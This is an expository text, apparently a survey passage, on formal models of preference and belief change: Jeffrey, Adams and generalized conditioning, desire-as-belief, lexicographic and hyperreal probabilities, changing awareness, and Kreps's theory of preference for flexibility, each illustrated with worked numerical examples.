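Jeffrey conditioning still holds fundamental desires fixed, but it lets both prior beliefs and information change. It is reversible as long as no member of the partition drops to probability zero. If the bather turns out to have been looking for his goggles, she can return to 0.5 and recover all her old attitudes. Someone who has become certain that the water is cold cannot do this by the same rule.

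### How a change in belief reaches a preference

A change in belief can change how desirable a prospect is. In one of Bradley's examples, a friend who may invite him to lunch serves either pizza, which he likes, or lasagne, which he can barely stomach. His wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, which convinces him that the friend would serve pizza if he invited him. This makes an invitation much more desirable to him.

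In another example, he enjoys eating outdoors but suffers from hay fever. Where lunch is held doesn't depend on the pollen count, so a low count doesn't make lunch outdoors any more likely. It does make it more attractive, because pollen would spoil it.

The lunch example requires a variant that Bradley names Adams conditioning, after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Bradley's probability of pizza given an invitation changes, while his probability of an invitation does not. The second condition is easy to violate. Bradley imagines turning down a trip to the seaside because his friends will go sailing, which he dislikes. Then he hears on the radio that the waves are too high for boats, and the trip becomes attractive. But his friends have probably heard the same report and may not go at all, and being there without them is the outcome he likes least, so he stays at home. He has to update once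 on the waves and again on what his friends will now do. Bradley offers no general rule for the second update and thinks it takes judgement.

An agent's own decisions raise a similar difficulty. If the woman on the beach decides to swim and becomes certain that she will, "she swims" has the same desirability as the tautology, so she seems to have lost her reason to swim. Bolker and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn put this puzzle to Jeffrey. Bradley replies that the puzzle comes from confusing her attitudes before the decision with her attitudes after it. Suppose that, still not knowing the temperature, she raises her probability of swimming from 0.5 to 0.9. The desirability of swimming falls from 2 to 1.2 and that of staying ashore falls from 0 to −0.8, so the gap between them is still 2. Once she is certain that she will swim, she has no open alternative to compare with swimming. As Jeffrey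 pointed out, her indifference then depends on her already carrying out her decision.

### When desires change too

Generalized conditioning, the third model, allows information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires all to change. Probabilities follow Jeffrey's rule, and desirabilities follow

V\*(X) = Σᵢ [V(X and Aᵢ) + V\*(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)]P\*(Aᵢ|X)

The desirability of each member of the partition rises or falls by its own amount, and the desirability of everything inside that member changes by the same amount. Only the comparisons within each member stay fixed.

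Suppose the woman on the beach knows that the water is cold and has chosen to stay ashore. Over the summer she comes to enjoy cold water, and the −6 in the table becomes 4. Swimming in cold water used to be 6 worse than staying ashore and is now 4 better, so her preference reverses a second time, although she has learned nothing new about the water. The partition into "warm" and "cold" cannot describe this change, because her preference between swimming and staying ashore given cold water has itself changed. The partition needs "she swims in cold water" as a separate member.

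Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, simplifies the formula for cases where probabilities stay the same:

V\*(X) = V(X) + Σᵢ [V\*(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)]P(Aᵢ|X)

This shows how a new taste changes the desirability of other prospects. If she had acquired it before learning the temperature, the desirability of swimming would have risen from 2 to 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7. A weekend at a mountain lake, which she thinks has a 0.6 chance of including a cold swim, would have gained 10 × 0.6 = 6. Bradley also keeps the tautology's value fixed, here by subtracting 2.5 from every desirability, which doesn't change the ranking.

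Bradley's main theorem gives conditions on an agent's preferences under which the model applies. Suppose that her rankings before and after the change both satisfy the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, and that a technical condition discussed below holds. If her preferences given each member of the partition stay the same, then some pair of probability and desirability functions represents her new ranking and comes from the old pair by generalized conditioning.

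The theorem does not determine which partition to use, and Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that any change fits some partition. In the beach example, we could make each of the four cases a separate member, and the model would then allow any new probabilities and desirabilities. We can derive a prediction from the model only if we choose a coarser partition in advance. For example, if the members are "she swims in cold water" and "she does not", she must still prefer a warm swim to a warm day ashore after the change. If that preference also reverses, we chose the wrong partition.

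### Did her beliefs change, or her desires?

Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. The theorem requires an agent's ranking of propositions to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to meet two further conditions. Under the first, averaging, an agent who prefers A to B must rank "A or B" between them if A and B are incompatible. The second, impartiality, relies on a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose the agent likes A and B equally, and C is better than both and incompatible with each. If she also likes "A or C" and "B or C" equally, A and B must have the same probability, because if A were more probable, "A or C" would rank further below C than "B or C" does. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result whatever third proposition we use.

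These conditions do not generally determine a single probability function. If P and V represent her ranking, so do

P\*(X) = P(X)[cV(X) + d]

V\*(X) = [aV(X) + b] / [cV(X) + d]

for any constants such that ad − bc is positive, cV(T) + d equals 1, and cV(X) + d is positive for every X. The stars here mark a second description of the same ranking, with no change over time.

On the beach, let a = 1.9, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9. The new values are as follows:

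| | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm swim | 0.25 | 10 | 0.475 | 10 |
| Cold swim | 0.25 | −6 | 0.075 | −38 |
| Warm, ashore | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Cold, ashore | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0 |

On the first description, she gives cold water a probability of 0.5 and mildly dislikes swimming in it. On the second, she gives it 0.3 and hates swimming in it. Yet both descriptions rank every proposition about the beach in the same order. Swimming has a desirability of 2 on the first and about 3.45 on the second, above staying ashore in both cases. (Bolker's theorem requires propositions that one can always divide further, so four cases only illustrate it.)

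If she moved from the first state of mind to the second, both her beliefs and her desires would change, but her ranking would not. An observer who knows only her preferences may therefore be unable to tell which of the two changed, even when those preferences satisfy every axiom. Savage's theory avoids this problem by assuming one utility scale for all states, which Jeffrey's theory does not assume.

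The ambiguity disappears if her desirabilities have no upper or lower bound, because cV(X) + d must be positive for every X. If c were positive, a bad enough proposition would make this expression negative, and if c were negative, a good enough one would. So c must be 0 and d must be 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and allows the desirabilities to differ only in scale and zero point. Bradley assumes unbounded preferences for this reason.

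This is a lot to assume about a person, because it requires that for any good prospect there is another a thousand times better, and for any bad one another a thousand times worse. Many people's values may not be like that. The alternative is to use evidence other than her preferences. An observer could ask whether she thinks warm and cold water equally likely. She would say yes on the first description and no on the second. But this gives up the aim of deriving belief from preference alone.

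### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms

Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's model with one by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which adapts a logical theory of belief revision to preferences. He uses the example of a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying some new menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent, she must change something else as well, and three strict orders are available:

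- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

Grüne-Yanoff first criticises Bradley's model as unrealistic because it starts from new desirabilities for every member of a partition, whereas people often start with a single changed comparison. For example, his favourite lunch place has 23 items on the menu, and he may change his mind about just two. He also objects that the model leaves out an important mechanism, which is how one reversal affects the rest of the partition. A diner needs to know this, but must work it out before applying the formula.

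The third criticism is that Bradley's model does not use information already contained in her preferences. Grüne-Yanoff defends a principle of conservatism, which says she should keep a preference unless she has reason to give it up. Changing preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of past reasoning, and plans and personal identity depend on fairly stable preferences. Hansson's model applies this principle by counting how many comparisons each new order changes. The first two orders change two comparisons each and the third changes all three, which rules out the third. Bradley's model gives no reason to prefer any of the three orders over the others.

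According to Grüne-Yanoff, gaps in her preferences also carry information. A second diner might prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese but never have compared Afghan with Chinese. If she first comes to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan, she can accept both changes without giving up any other preference. Someone who had already ranked Afghan above Chinese would have to give up another preference. Desirability functions cannot distinguish the two diners, because any function that puts Afghan above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese also puts Afghan above Chinese.

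Lastly, he argues that adding a measure of similarity to Bradley's model may make its recommendations worse. One measure counts how many options receive new desirabilities. If someone ranks four options A, B, C, D and then comes to prefer C to A, moving A to the bottom counts as a minimal change, although it reverses three comparisons and moving A just below C would reverse only two. Another measure adds up differences in desirability, but in the restaurant case it treats all three new rankings as equally close to the old one.

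The complaint about ambiguity may be weaker than it looks, because the example leaves out why the diner changed her mind. If she discovered that she loves Sichuan pepper, Chinese should move to the top and the other two should stay in order. If she grew tired of Afghan food, Afghan should move to the bottom. Counting comparisons does not settle which of these two orders is right either. As Grüne-Yanoff concedes, even the third order can be right. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar, whatever lifts Chinese above one may lift it above the other. Hansson's model has trouble including such reasons.

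Grüne-Yanoff also restricts the comparison to preference changes not caused by new beliefs, and admits that this mostly disadvantages Bradley. Bradley's Bayesian model represents degrees of belief and desire and how they interact, which Hansson's does not. For example, it can be used to calculate how a new taste for cold water changes the value of a lake weekend. But it is little help to someone who knows only that one preference between two options has changed.

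The criticism about gaps is harder to answer. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), Bradley rejects the assumption that rational people must have opinions about everything and develops an account of how they form and withdraw attitudes. But if he represents an incomplete state of mind by a set of probability–desirability pairs, the second diner still poses a problem. Every pair that fits her two stated preferences ranks Afghan above Chinese, so the set cannot leave that comparison open. Bradley could reply that she is already committed to the missing preference, since it is the only consistent way to fill the gap. That may be true, but she gives up less by abandoning a preference she never formed than by abandoning one she had formed.

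### Whether a desire is a belief about value

Generalized conditioning treats a change of desire as different from a change of belief. If desiring something were just believing it to be good, a change of desire would be a change of belief. The woman who comes to enjoy cold water, for example, would only have changed her mind about whether cold swims are good. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, contrast this idea with the view they attribute to David Hume, that beliefs represent the world and desires motivate.

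The Desire-as-Belief thesis, as Stefánsson defines it in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, is that a rational agent desires a proposition exactly to the degree that she believes it to be desirable. If A° is the proposition that A is good, and desirability runs from 0 to 1, this means that

V(A) = P(A°)

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that this equation conflicts with Bayesian decision theory. One of his arguments assumes Invariance, the premise that a proposition's desirability does not depend on whether it is true. Learning A then leaves V(A) unchanged, but the probability of A° becomes P(A°|A). Since the equation has to hold both before and after learning A, P(A°) must equal P(A°|A). This means that whether A is true can be no evidence about whether A is good.

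This independence would have to hold whatever she learns, but it does not. If A and A° are independent and each has probability 0.5, there are four equally likely cases. When she learns that at least one of them is true, three cases remain, each with probability 1/3. A° is true in two of these cases, so its probability is 2/3. A is also true in two, but A° is true in only one of those two, so P(A°|A) is still 1/2. The two probabilities are no longer equal, so the equation must fail either now or after she learns A.

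In *Desire Expectation Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson reject the argument because they think Invariance is false. They reason that if an agent already knows A, then A is no news to her, so its desirability should equal that of the tautology. Bradley's definition has this consequence, since V(A|A) = V(A) − V(A) + V(T) = V(T). The rival definition gives V(A|A) = V(A), which is Invariance. According to Stefánsson, Jeffrey and Joyce make the same assumption as Lewis.

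The two definitions order conditional prospects in the same way, so preferences can't be used to decide between them. The dispute is about what "desirability" should measure. Someone who has recovered from an illness does not hope for news of her recovery, which favours Bradley's definition. But she is still glad to have recovered and might give up a great deal to stay well, so there is also a sense in which people can want what they already have.

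Rejecting Invariance does not save the simple equation either. If V(A|A) equals V(T) for every A, then P(A°|A) must be the same number for every A. Suppose one person is certain that she has recovered, and another is certain that she has broken her leg. The first would have to be exactly as confident that her recovery is good as the second is that her broken leg is good. A defender of the thesis therefore has to change the equation too, perhaps by letting the content of A° depend on what the agent already knows.

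## Evidence that had probability zero or was never considered

Suppose an investor is certain that the market will not crash, and then it does. She cannot update by Bayes's rule, since that would require dividing by zero. Her old plans do not help either, because she was indifferent between any two plans that differed only in their payoffs after a crash.

Game theorists often face this problem. For example, a firm threatens a price war if a rival enters its market, and the rival stays out. Everyone was certain it would, so entry had probability zero. But whether the rival was right to stay out depends on what the firm would have done after entry, so a theorist needs to know what the firm would believe and prefer in a situation it was sure would not arise.

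Telling agents never to give probability zero to anything possible works for a short list of possibilities, but not in general. If a dart can land on any point of a board, at most countably many of those points can have positive probability, so the dart can land on a point that had probability zero.

### Probabilities in levels

In 1991 the economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel replaced the agent's single probability function with a sequence of them. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) suggests thinking of the sequence as hypotheses about how the world works. The agent relies on her main hypothesis until she observes something that had probability zero under that hypothesis, and then switches to the next one.

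To compare two options, she calculates their expected utilities using the first probability function. If they are equal, she uses the second function, and so on. This is called lexicographic expected utility because dictionaries order words in the same way, by their first letter and then by their second if the first letters match.

Suppose the investor's main hypothesis is that there will be a boom or a slump, and her fallback hypothesis is that there will be a crash, either short or long. She can buy one of two funds:

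| | Boom | Slump | Short crash | Long crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-level probability | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Utility of fund A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Utility of fund B | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both funds have a first-level expected utility of 7. On the second level, A has 2 and B has 3, so she prefers B. If A were worth 10.01 in a boom, its first-level expected utility would be 7.005 and she would prefer A, however badly it did in a crash.

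When she learns that an event has occurred, she drops every level that gave it probability zero and applies Bayes's rule to the remaining levels. After a crash, she drops the first level and values A at 2 and B at 3. If she then learns that the crash will be short, she values A at 8 and B at 0. Savage's conditional preferences also become informative again, because two plans that differ only after a crash are tied on the first level, so she compares them on the second.

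This investor violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Let C be an option worth 6 in every state, so that she prefers B to A and A to C. Continuity requires some lottery between B and C to be exactly as good to her as A. But any chance of C brings the lottery's first-level value below 7 and makes it worse than A, while a lottery with no chance of C is B, which is better than A. As Cruz Sanchez explains, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel obtained their representation by relaxing continuity in a setting with finitely many states.

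The investor would not give up even 0.01 of first-level utility to protect herself from ruin in a crash. This would seem reckless if she thought a crash was merely very unlikely, but she would then be giving it a positive probability and should include it on the first level. The lower levels are for events that she would pay nothing to insure against.

### An infinitesimal weight

We can combine the levels into a single number by using hyperreal numbers. These extend the real numbers with infinitesimals, which are numbers such as ε that are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. With two levels, an option's value is

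EU₁ + ε·EU₂

A is then worth 7 + 2ε and B is worth 7 + 3ε, so B is slightly better. If A improves to 7.005 + 2ε, it overtakes B, because 0.005 is greater than ε. (Strictly, the weights should be 1 − ε and ε so that the probabilities sum to one, but this does not affect the ranking.)

The advantage of this version is that Bayes's rule works unchanged. A crash has probability ε and a long crash has probability 0.75ε, so the probability of a long crash given a crash is 0.75ε/ε = 0.75. The averaging condition also holds, and her valuation after a crash has weight ε in her valuation today.

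Halpern proves that the two versions are equivalent when there are finitely many states. For every sequence of probability functions, there is a hyperreal probability function that ranks all options in the same way, whatever their utilities, and the converse holds. It does not matter which infinitesimal we choose. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel had already shown that a preference has a representation of one kind if and only if it has one of the other, but they did not settle whether the right hyperreal probabilities depend on the agent's utility function.

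An older approach, dating back to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti, takes conditional probabilities as basic instead of deriving them by division. The investor then has a probability for a long crash given a crash, even though a crash has probability zero. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to a sequence of probability functions in which no two give positive probability to the same state. The approach is enough for updating, but it cannot represent every lexicographic preference.

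For example, suppose someone thinks a coin is almost exactly fair but leans very slightly towards heads. For equal prizes she would rather bet on heads, but any increase in the prize for tails makes her switch. No ordinary probability fits these preferences. If heads had a probability above 1/2, a small enough increase in the prize for tails would not make her switch, and if it had a probability of exactly 1/2, she would be indifferent when the prizes are equal. Two levels of probability do fit them, with heads at 1/2 on the first level and 1 on the second. Conditional probabilities cannot represent this lean, because the probability of heads given "heads or tails" is 1/2.

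With infinitely many states, hyperreal probabilities can represent preferences that levels cannot. Halpern imagines someone betting on a natural number chosen at random, where every number seems equally likely. She is indifferent between bets on any two single numbers, and prefers a bet on two numbers to a bet on one. If each number has infinitesimal probability ε, a set of n numbers has probability nε, which gives the right ranking. With levels, her indifference between single numbers means that each level must give them all the same probability. If that probability were positive, enough numbers together would have a probability greater than one. It must therefore be zero on every level, which would make her indifferent between betting on one number and betting on two.

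In *When No Price Is Right*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use hyperreal utilities to represent a much wider class of preferences. They describe an agent by the trades she is willing to make. Her willingness must depend only on the net change a trade would bring, and if she accepts two trades, she must also accept any positive multiples of them together. They do not assume continuity, and they allow her to leave some options unranked. They prove that there is always a hyperreal utility function that agrees with her preferences, meaning that it never gives an option a lower value than something she would trade for it. They also show how to extend her preferences to a larger set of options.

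Under further conditions, this utility is an expected value, though the utility of an outcome may vary with the state. Because it may vary, the representation does not by itself determine what the agent believes, as we saw with the walker for whom every outcome counts double when it rains.

### A separate utility function for each level

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel let probabilities vary from level to level but use the same utility function at every level. Cruz Sanchez lets the utility function vary too, since investors might become more cautious after a catastrophe, and he allows infinitely many levels. His paper is a preprint, and he gives part of the main proof only as a sketch.

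His model starts with the agent's overall ranking of acts and, for each event A, the ranking she would have if she learned that A had occurred. He defines null events relative to other events. An event B that is part of A is null at A if removing B from A would not change her ranking given A. A crash can therefore be null at the set of all states without being null at itself.

Six of his axioms restate Savage's conditions for the rankings given each event:

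- Her ranking given A depends only on what acts yield inside A.
- If A is divided into two parts, and she ranks f at least as high as g given each part, she also does so given A. If she strictly prefers f given one part, and that part is not null at A, she strictly prefers f given A.
- She ranks sure outcomes in the same order given every non-empty event.
- Given A, the size of the prize does not affect which of two events inside A she would rather bet on.
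- She prefers some sure outcome to another.
- If she prefers f to g given A, we can divide A into finitely many pieces so small that replacing either act by a given sure outcome on any one piece does not change her preference.

The last axiom is demanding because it applies to every non-empty event. An event with only one state cannot be divided, so the axiom rules out such events. Examples with a few states can therefore only illustrate the theory.

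These axioms sort events into classes. Two non-empty events belong to the same class if neither is null at their union. For example, a boom and a slump are in the same class, but a crash is in a lower one because the crash is null at "boom or crash". Each class has its own utility function, unique up to scale and zero point, and each event in the class has its own unique probability function. Within a class, Bayes's rule connects the probabilities given a larger event with those given a smaller one.

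Two more axioms connect these classes to the overall ranking. Under the separability axiom, there is a collection of key events with two properties. First, if an event is null at every key event that contains it, it is null at every event that contains it. Second, if a larger event A contains a key event E, then either E is null at A, or only E matters at A, so her rankings given A and given E are the same. For the investor, the key events are "any state" and "crash".

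Under the remaining axiom, she ranks f at least as high as g overall if and only if, for every key event given which she prefers g, there is a larger key event given which she prefers f. So a preference on a higher level overrides a preference on a lower one. Together, the eight axioms imply that each key event E has a unique probability function P_E and a utility function u_E, unique up to scale and zero point, such that comparing expected utilities level by level reproduces her overall ranking.

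Suppose the investor owns shares that will pay 100 if a company wins a court case and nothing if it loses. She gives each verdict a probability of 1/2, with or without a crash, and can sell the shares for 40 before the verdict. On the first level her utility for money is linear, and on the crash level it is the square root of the amount:

| | Keep the shares | Sell for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No crash, u(x) = x | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 40 |
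| Crash, u(x) = √x | 0.5 × √100 = 5 | √40 ≈ 6.3 |

She keeps the shares in ordinary times and sells them in a crash, even though she thinks the company's chances are the same.

The axiom on sure outcomes allows her tastes to differ between levels only in how much risk she will accept. She ranks 100 above 40 and 40 above nothing on both levels, so both utility functions must increase with money, but the gaps in utility between these outcomes can differ. If she ranked a rich and busy life above a modest and quiet one before the crash, she must still do so afterwards. The model therefore cannot represent an investor who comes to care more about her evenings than about money because of the crash.

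Even this much variation depends on what we count as an outcome. If "an even chance of 100 or nothing" were itself an outcome, the same axiom would fix how she ranks it against a sure 40, so a crash could not change her choice. Cruz Sanchez can let attitudes to risk differ between levels only when a mixture of outcomes is not itself an outcome. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel treat lotteries as outcomes, which is why they obtain one utility function for all levels.

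Her attitude to risk also cannot vary between events in the same class. Suppose an ordinary event and a crash event had the same positive probability, and her utility for money were equal to the amount in ordinary times and to its square root in a crash. For a prize of 100, she would rather bet on the ordinary event, because the prize would have a utility of 100 in ordinary times and 10 in a crash. For a prize of 0.25, she would rather bet on the crash event, because the utilities would be 0.25 and 0.5. The size of the prize would then affect which event she bets on, which would violate the fourth axiom. This cannot happen if the crash is on a lower level, because she then always prefers a bet on an ordinary event with positive first-level probability to a bet on a crash.

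The model therefore has an awkward discontinuity. A crash can make the investor more cautious if she gave it probability zero, but not if she gave it a probability of one in a million. This is an implausible description of investors, since many who become cautious in a crash had presumably thought one was possible.

It is also debatable whether her preferences change at all. Before any crash, the plan of always keeping the shares has a value of 50 + 5ε for her, and the plan of keeping them unless there is a crash has a value of about 50 + 6.3ε. So she already prefers to sell if a crash comes. The crash changes which part of her original ranking applies, as a positive test result did for the patient.

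### A stronger test of conditional preference

So far, we have taken the investor's ranking given each event as part of the model. Cruz Sanchez shows that we can recover these rankings from the investor's overall ranking, but Savage's definition of conditional preference is not enough, because it does not distinguish a preference on an event's own level from a tie that a lower level breaks.

For example, let f pay 50 in ordinary times and 60 in a crash, and let g pay 50 in every state. Both acts have a first-level expected utility of 50, and she prefers f because it does better on the second level. Savage's definition therefore implies that she prefers f given the set of all states. In Cruz Sanchez's model, however, her ranking given that event uses only first-level expected utility, so she is indifferent.

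He solves this by checking whether a preference remains after small changes. She prefers f to g given A if she does so by Savage's definition and, for any sure outcome k, we can divide A into finitely many pieces such that she still prefers f after we replace its outcomes by k on any one piece. The same must hold when we replace g's outcomes instead.

The preference in the example fails this test. However finely we divide the states, some piece has a positive first-level probability p. If we replace f's payment of 50 with nothing on that piece, f's expected utility drops to 50 × (1 − p), which is less than g's 50. Her preference for keeping the shares in ordinary times passes, because the two options' expected utilities differ by 10. On a piece with probability 0.01, replacing the shares' payment with nothing lowers their expected utility by at most 1, and replacing the sale price of 40 with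 100 raises the expected utility of selling by 0.6.

An observer could therefore, in principle, learn all of her conditional rankings by offering her choices between acts and slightly altered versions of them. But Cruz Sanchez conceded that he still had to impose the order of the levels in advance, and hoped to derive it from the other axioms in later work.

His notion of conditioning also makes the investor indifferent between f and g given the set of all states, even though she prefers f to g overall. Learning that some state or other obtains tells her nothing, so it should not remove a preference. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's rule avoids this problem because it keeps every level that gives the event a positive probability, and so keeps the tie-breakers.

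### Possibilities that the agent had not conceived

The investor had at least thought of a crash, but the tenant had never thought of working from home, so she had no such event on any level. When it occurs to her, she has to add a new column to her table and has no old conditional probabilities to fill it with.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent discovers a new possibility, the rule takes its probability from the old ones in proportion to their own probabilities. Bayes's rule does the reverse when she rules out a possibility, sharing its probability among the remaining ones in proportion to theirs.

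*Savage's Theorem under changing awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) generalizes Savage's theory to agents whose awareness changes. In each context, the agent has her own set of states and outcomes, which may leave out some real possibilities or fail to distinguish between them. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may not think of a tsunami at all, or may think of "a tsunami" as a single possibility without considering which direction it could come from.

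Dietrich gives six axioms under which the agent maximizes expected utility in every context and follows two main rules when her awareness changes:

- The utilities of the outcomes that she still conceives in the same way change only in scale and zero point.
- The probabilities of the events that she still conceives in the same way all change by the same factor.

Under a third rule, enough probabilities never change, and Dietrich interprets these as objective risks. If awareness stays fixed, his axioms reduce to Savage's.

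Suppose the tenant originally considers two possibilities, that her office stays in the centre and that it moves to the suburbs, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After it occurs to her that she could work from home, she gives that a probability of 0.5:

| | Office in the centre | Office in the suburbs | Works from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | not considered |
| New probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
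| Utility of the flat above the bar | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Utility of the quiet flat | 6 | 5 | 8 |

At first, the flat above the bar has an expected utility of 6.8 and the quiet flat has 5.6. Afterwards they have 3.4 and 6.8, so her preference reverses. But given that she works at the office, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 again, and she still prefers the flat above the bar by 6.8 to 5.6. So she keeps her old preference, conditional on the possibilities she used to consider.

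The rules do not determine how likely the new possibility is or how good its outcomes are. If she gave working from home a probability of 0.1, she would still choose the flat above the bar, and she would switch only above about 0.13. The averaging condition does not help either, because before the idea of working from home occurred to her, she could not give any probability to valuing the flat above the bar at 3.4 because of that idea.

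In this example, we could keep the old utilities. Dietrich shows that this is not always possible, whereas Karni and Vierø had found that only probabilities need to change. Suppose an agent moves between three contexts, and each pair of contexts shares two outcomes. We can choose the utility scale in the second context to match the first on the two outcomes they share, and then choose the scale in the third to match the second. The third scale is then fixed, and the difference in utility between the two outcomes it shares with the first context may be 1 in the first and 2 in the third.

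Together, the two rules imply a kind of conservatism. If two acts involve only events and outcomes that the agent conceives in the same way as before, she ranks them as she did before, given those events. This is stricter than Cruz Sanchez's requirement after a crash, because it fixes the agent's attitude to risk among the old outcomes as well as her ranking of them.

### When a new possibility changes the old comparisons

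Sometimes a new possibility affects how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose some silver is missing from a house, and a detective suspects either the gardener or the cook. Without other evidence, she would think them equally likely, but there is mud on the floor, so she gives the gardener a probability of 0.8 and the cook 0.2. Then it occurs to her for the first time that the dog may have brought in the mud. If it did, the mud is no evidence against either suspect. She gives this possibility a probability of 0.5, so the gardener's probability falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If she will accuse someone only if she is at least 70% sure, she should no longer accuse him.

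The odds against the gardener have fallen from 4:1 to less than 2:1. A rule that kept the relative probabilities of "the gardener did it" and "the cook did it" fixed would be wrong here. She has received no new evidence about either suspect and has only noticed another explanation for the evidence she already had.

Dietrich's rule can avoid this result in different ways, depending on how we describe the detective's original state of mind. If her original possibilities were simply "gardener" and "cook", each now divides into a case with the dog and a case without it, so neither survives intact and the rule does not constrain her new probabilities. If she was instead tacitly assuming that the thief had brought in the mud, her original possibilities survive as "gardener, without the dog" and "cook, without the dog". Their new probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, which are still in the ratio of 4 to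 1, as the rule requires.

Both descriptions seem reasonable, and it is not clear that anything in the detective's mind made one of them correct before she thought of the dog. Dietrich allows an observer to base the description on how a problem is framed, on what the agent reports or on her choices. But the observer has to choose the description before seeing the new probabilities, because otherwise the observer could make almost any revision fit the rule.

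The rule for utilities faces a similar problem. Suppose a runner knows of only two races, one in her village and one in the county. Losing is worth 0 to her, winning the village race 8 and winning the county race 10. She prefers a sure win in the village race to a gamble with an even chance of winning the county race or losing, because the gamble is worth only 5. Then she hears of the national championships, and the village race no longer impresses her. On a new scale, losing is worth 0, winning the village race 2, the county race 5 and the national championships 20. She now prefers the gamble, which is worth 2.5, to the sure village win.

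This violates Dietrich's rule. If losing is worth 0 and winning the county race is worth 5, winning the village race should be worth 4, and she should still prefer it to the gamble. Yet her reaction does not seem irrational.

A defender of the rule could say that hearing of the championships changed her tastes as well as her awareness, much as a death can make a sociable person stop liking parties. Or they could say that winning the village race is no longer the same outcome, because it used to mean being nearly as good as any runner she could imagine. Either reply may be right about a particular runner. But if we can give one of these replies whenever a comparison between old outcomes changes, we can no longer use the rule to predict her choices. Stigler and Becker faced the same difficulty when they redescribed goods to keep tastes fixed.

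## Kreps and the value of keeping options open

The runner could not foresee how her tastes would change, because she had never heard of the race that changed them. But people often expect their tastes to change without knowing how. Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant months ahead. The first option serves only fish, the second only steak, and the third both. If she knew she would want fish that night, the third restaurant would be no better for her than the first. If she would pay more for the third than for either of the others, the obvious explanation is that she does not know what she will want.

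Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) builds a theory on this observation. It starts from how an agent now ranks menus, which are sets of options from which she will choose one later. Someone who is certain of her later taste values a menu at the value of its best option, so {fish, steak} ties with the better of {fish} and {steak}. If the agent strictly prefers {fish, steak} to each of them alone, no single later taste can explain her ranking. Kreps therefore infers her possible tastes from her desire for flexibility, much as Savage inferred probabilities from bets.

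### Kreps's two axioms

Kreps considers menus made from a finite set of options and assumes that the agent's ranking of them is complete and transitive. He adds two axioms:

- If menu x contains every option in menu y, she ranks x at least as high as y.
- If adding the options in y to x makes no difference to her, then adding them to a larger menu that contains x makes no difference either. In symbols, if x ~ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ~ x ∪ y ∪ z for every menu z, where ~ means indifference.

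The first axiom means that extra options never hurt, which someone who fears temptation would deny. The second means, for example, that if adding salad to a menu of fish is worthless to a diner, adding it to a menu of fish and steak is worthless too. Presumably the salad adds nothing because she will like fish at least as much whatever her mood, and that is still true when steak is available.

Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a finite set S of possible tastes, and a utility U(b, s) for each option b under each taste s, such that the agent ranks menus by

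V(x) = Σ_{s in S} max_{b in x} U(b, s)

We value a menu by finding the utility of its best option for each taste and adding these utilities up. We derive both the tastes and their utilities from the person's ranking of menus, so the theory does not start with a list of tastes or states of the world.

For this reason, Kreps suggested in 1992 that the theory could also describe people who know they have overlooked something. The tenant who has never thought of working from home may still prefer a lease she can end early, because she expects something unforeseen to come up. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, took this as their main motivation, but found it awkward that the formula describes someone who cannot list what might happen as if she had a complete list of how she might feel about it. They left open whether she foresees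 these feelings or only chooses as if she did.

### Different tastes behind the same ranking

Kreps's tastes are far from unique. Suppose the diner prefers any menu of three dishes to any menu of two, and any menu of two to any menu of one, but does not care which dishes they are. Here are two sets of tastes that fit her ranking, adapted from an example by Dekel and colleagues:

| | Fish | Steak | Salad |
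|---|---|---|---|
| First set, taste 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First set, taste 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First set, taste 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second set, taste 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second set, taste 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second set, taste 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes have values of 1, 2 and 3 under the first set of tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both sets rank longer menus higher, though they have no taste in common. She may not even be uncertain about what she will want, since someone who simply enjoys having a choice could rank menus the same way.

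The sum in Kreps's formula is not informative either, because he showed that any other strictly increasing rule for combining the utilities represents exactly the same class of rankings. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, obtained an additive formula even after relaxing both of Kreps's axioms. So if a sum fits someone's ranking of a few dishes, that is very weak evidence that she is averaging over her future tastes.

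### Menus of lotteries

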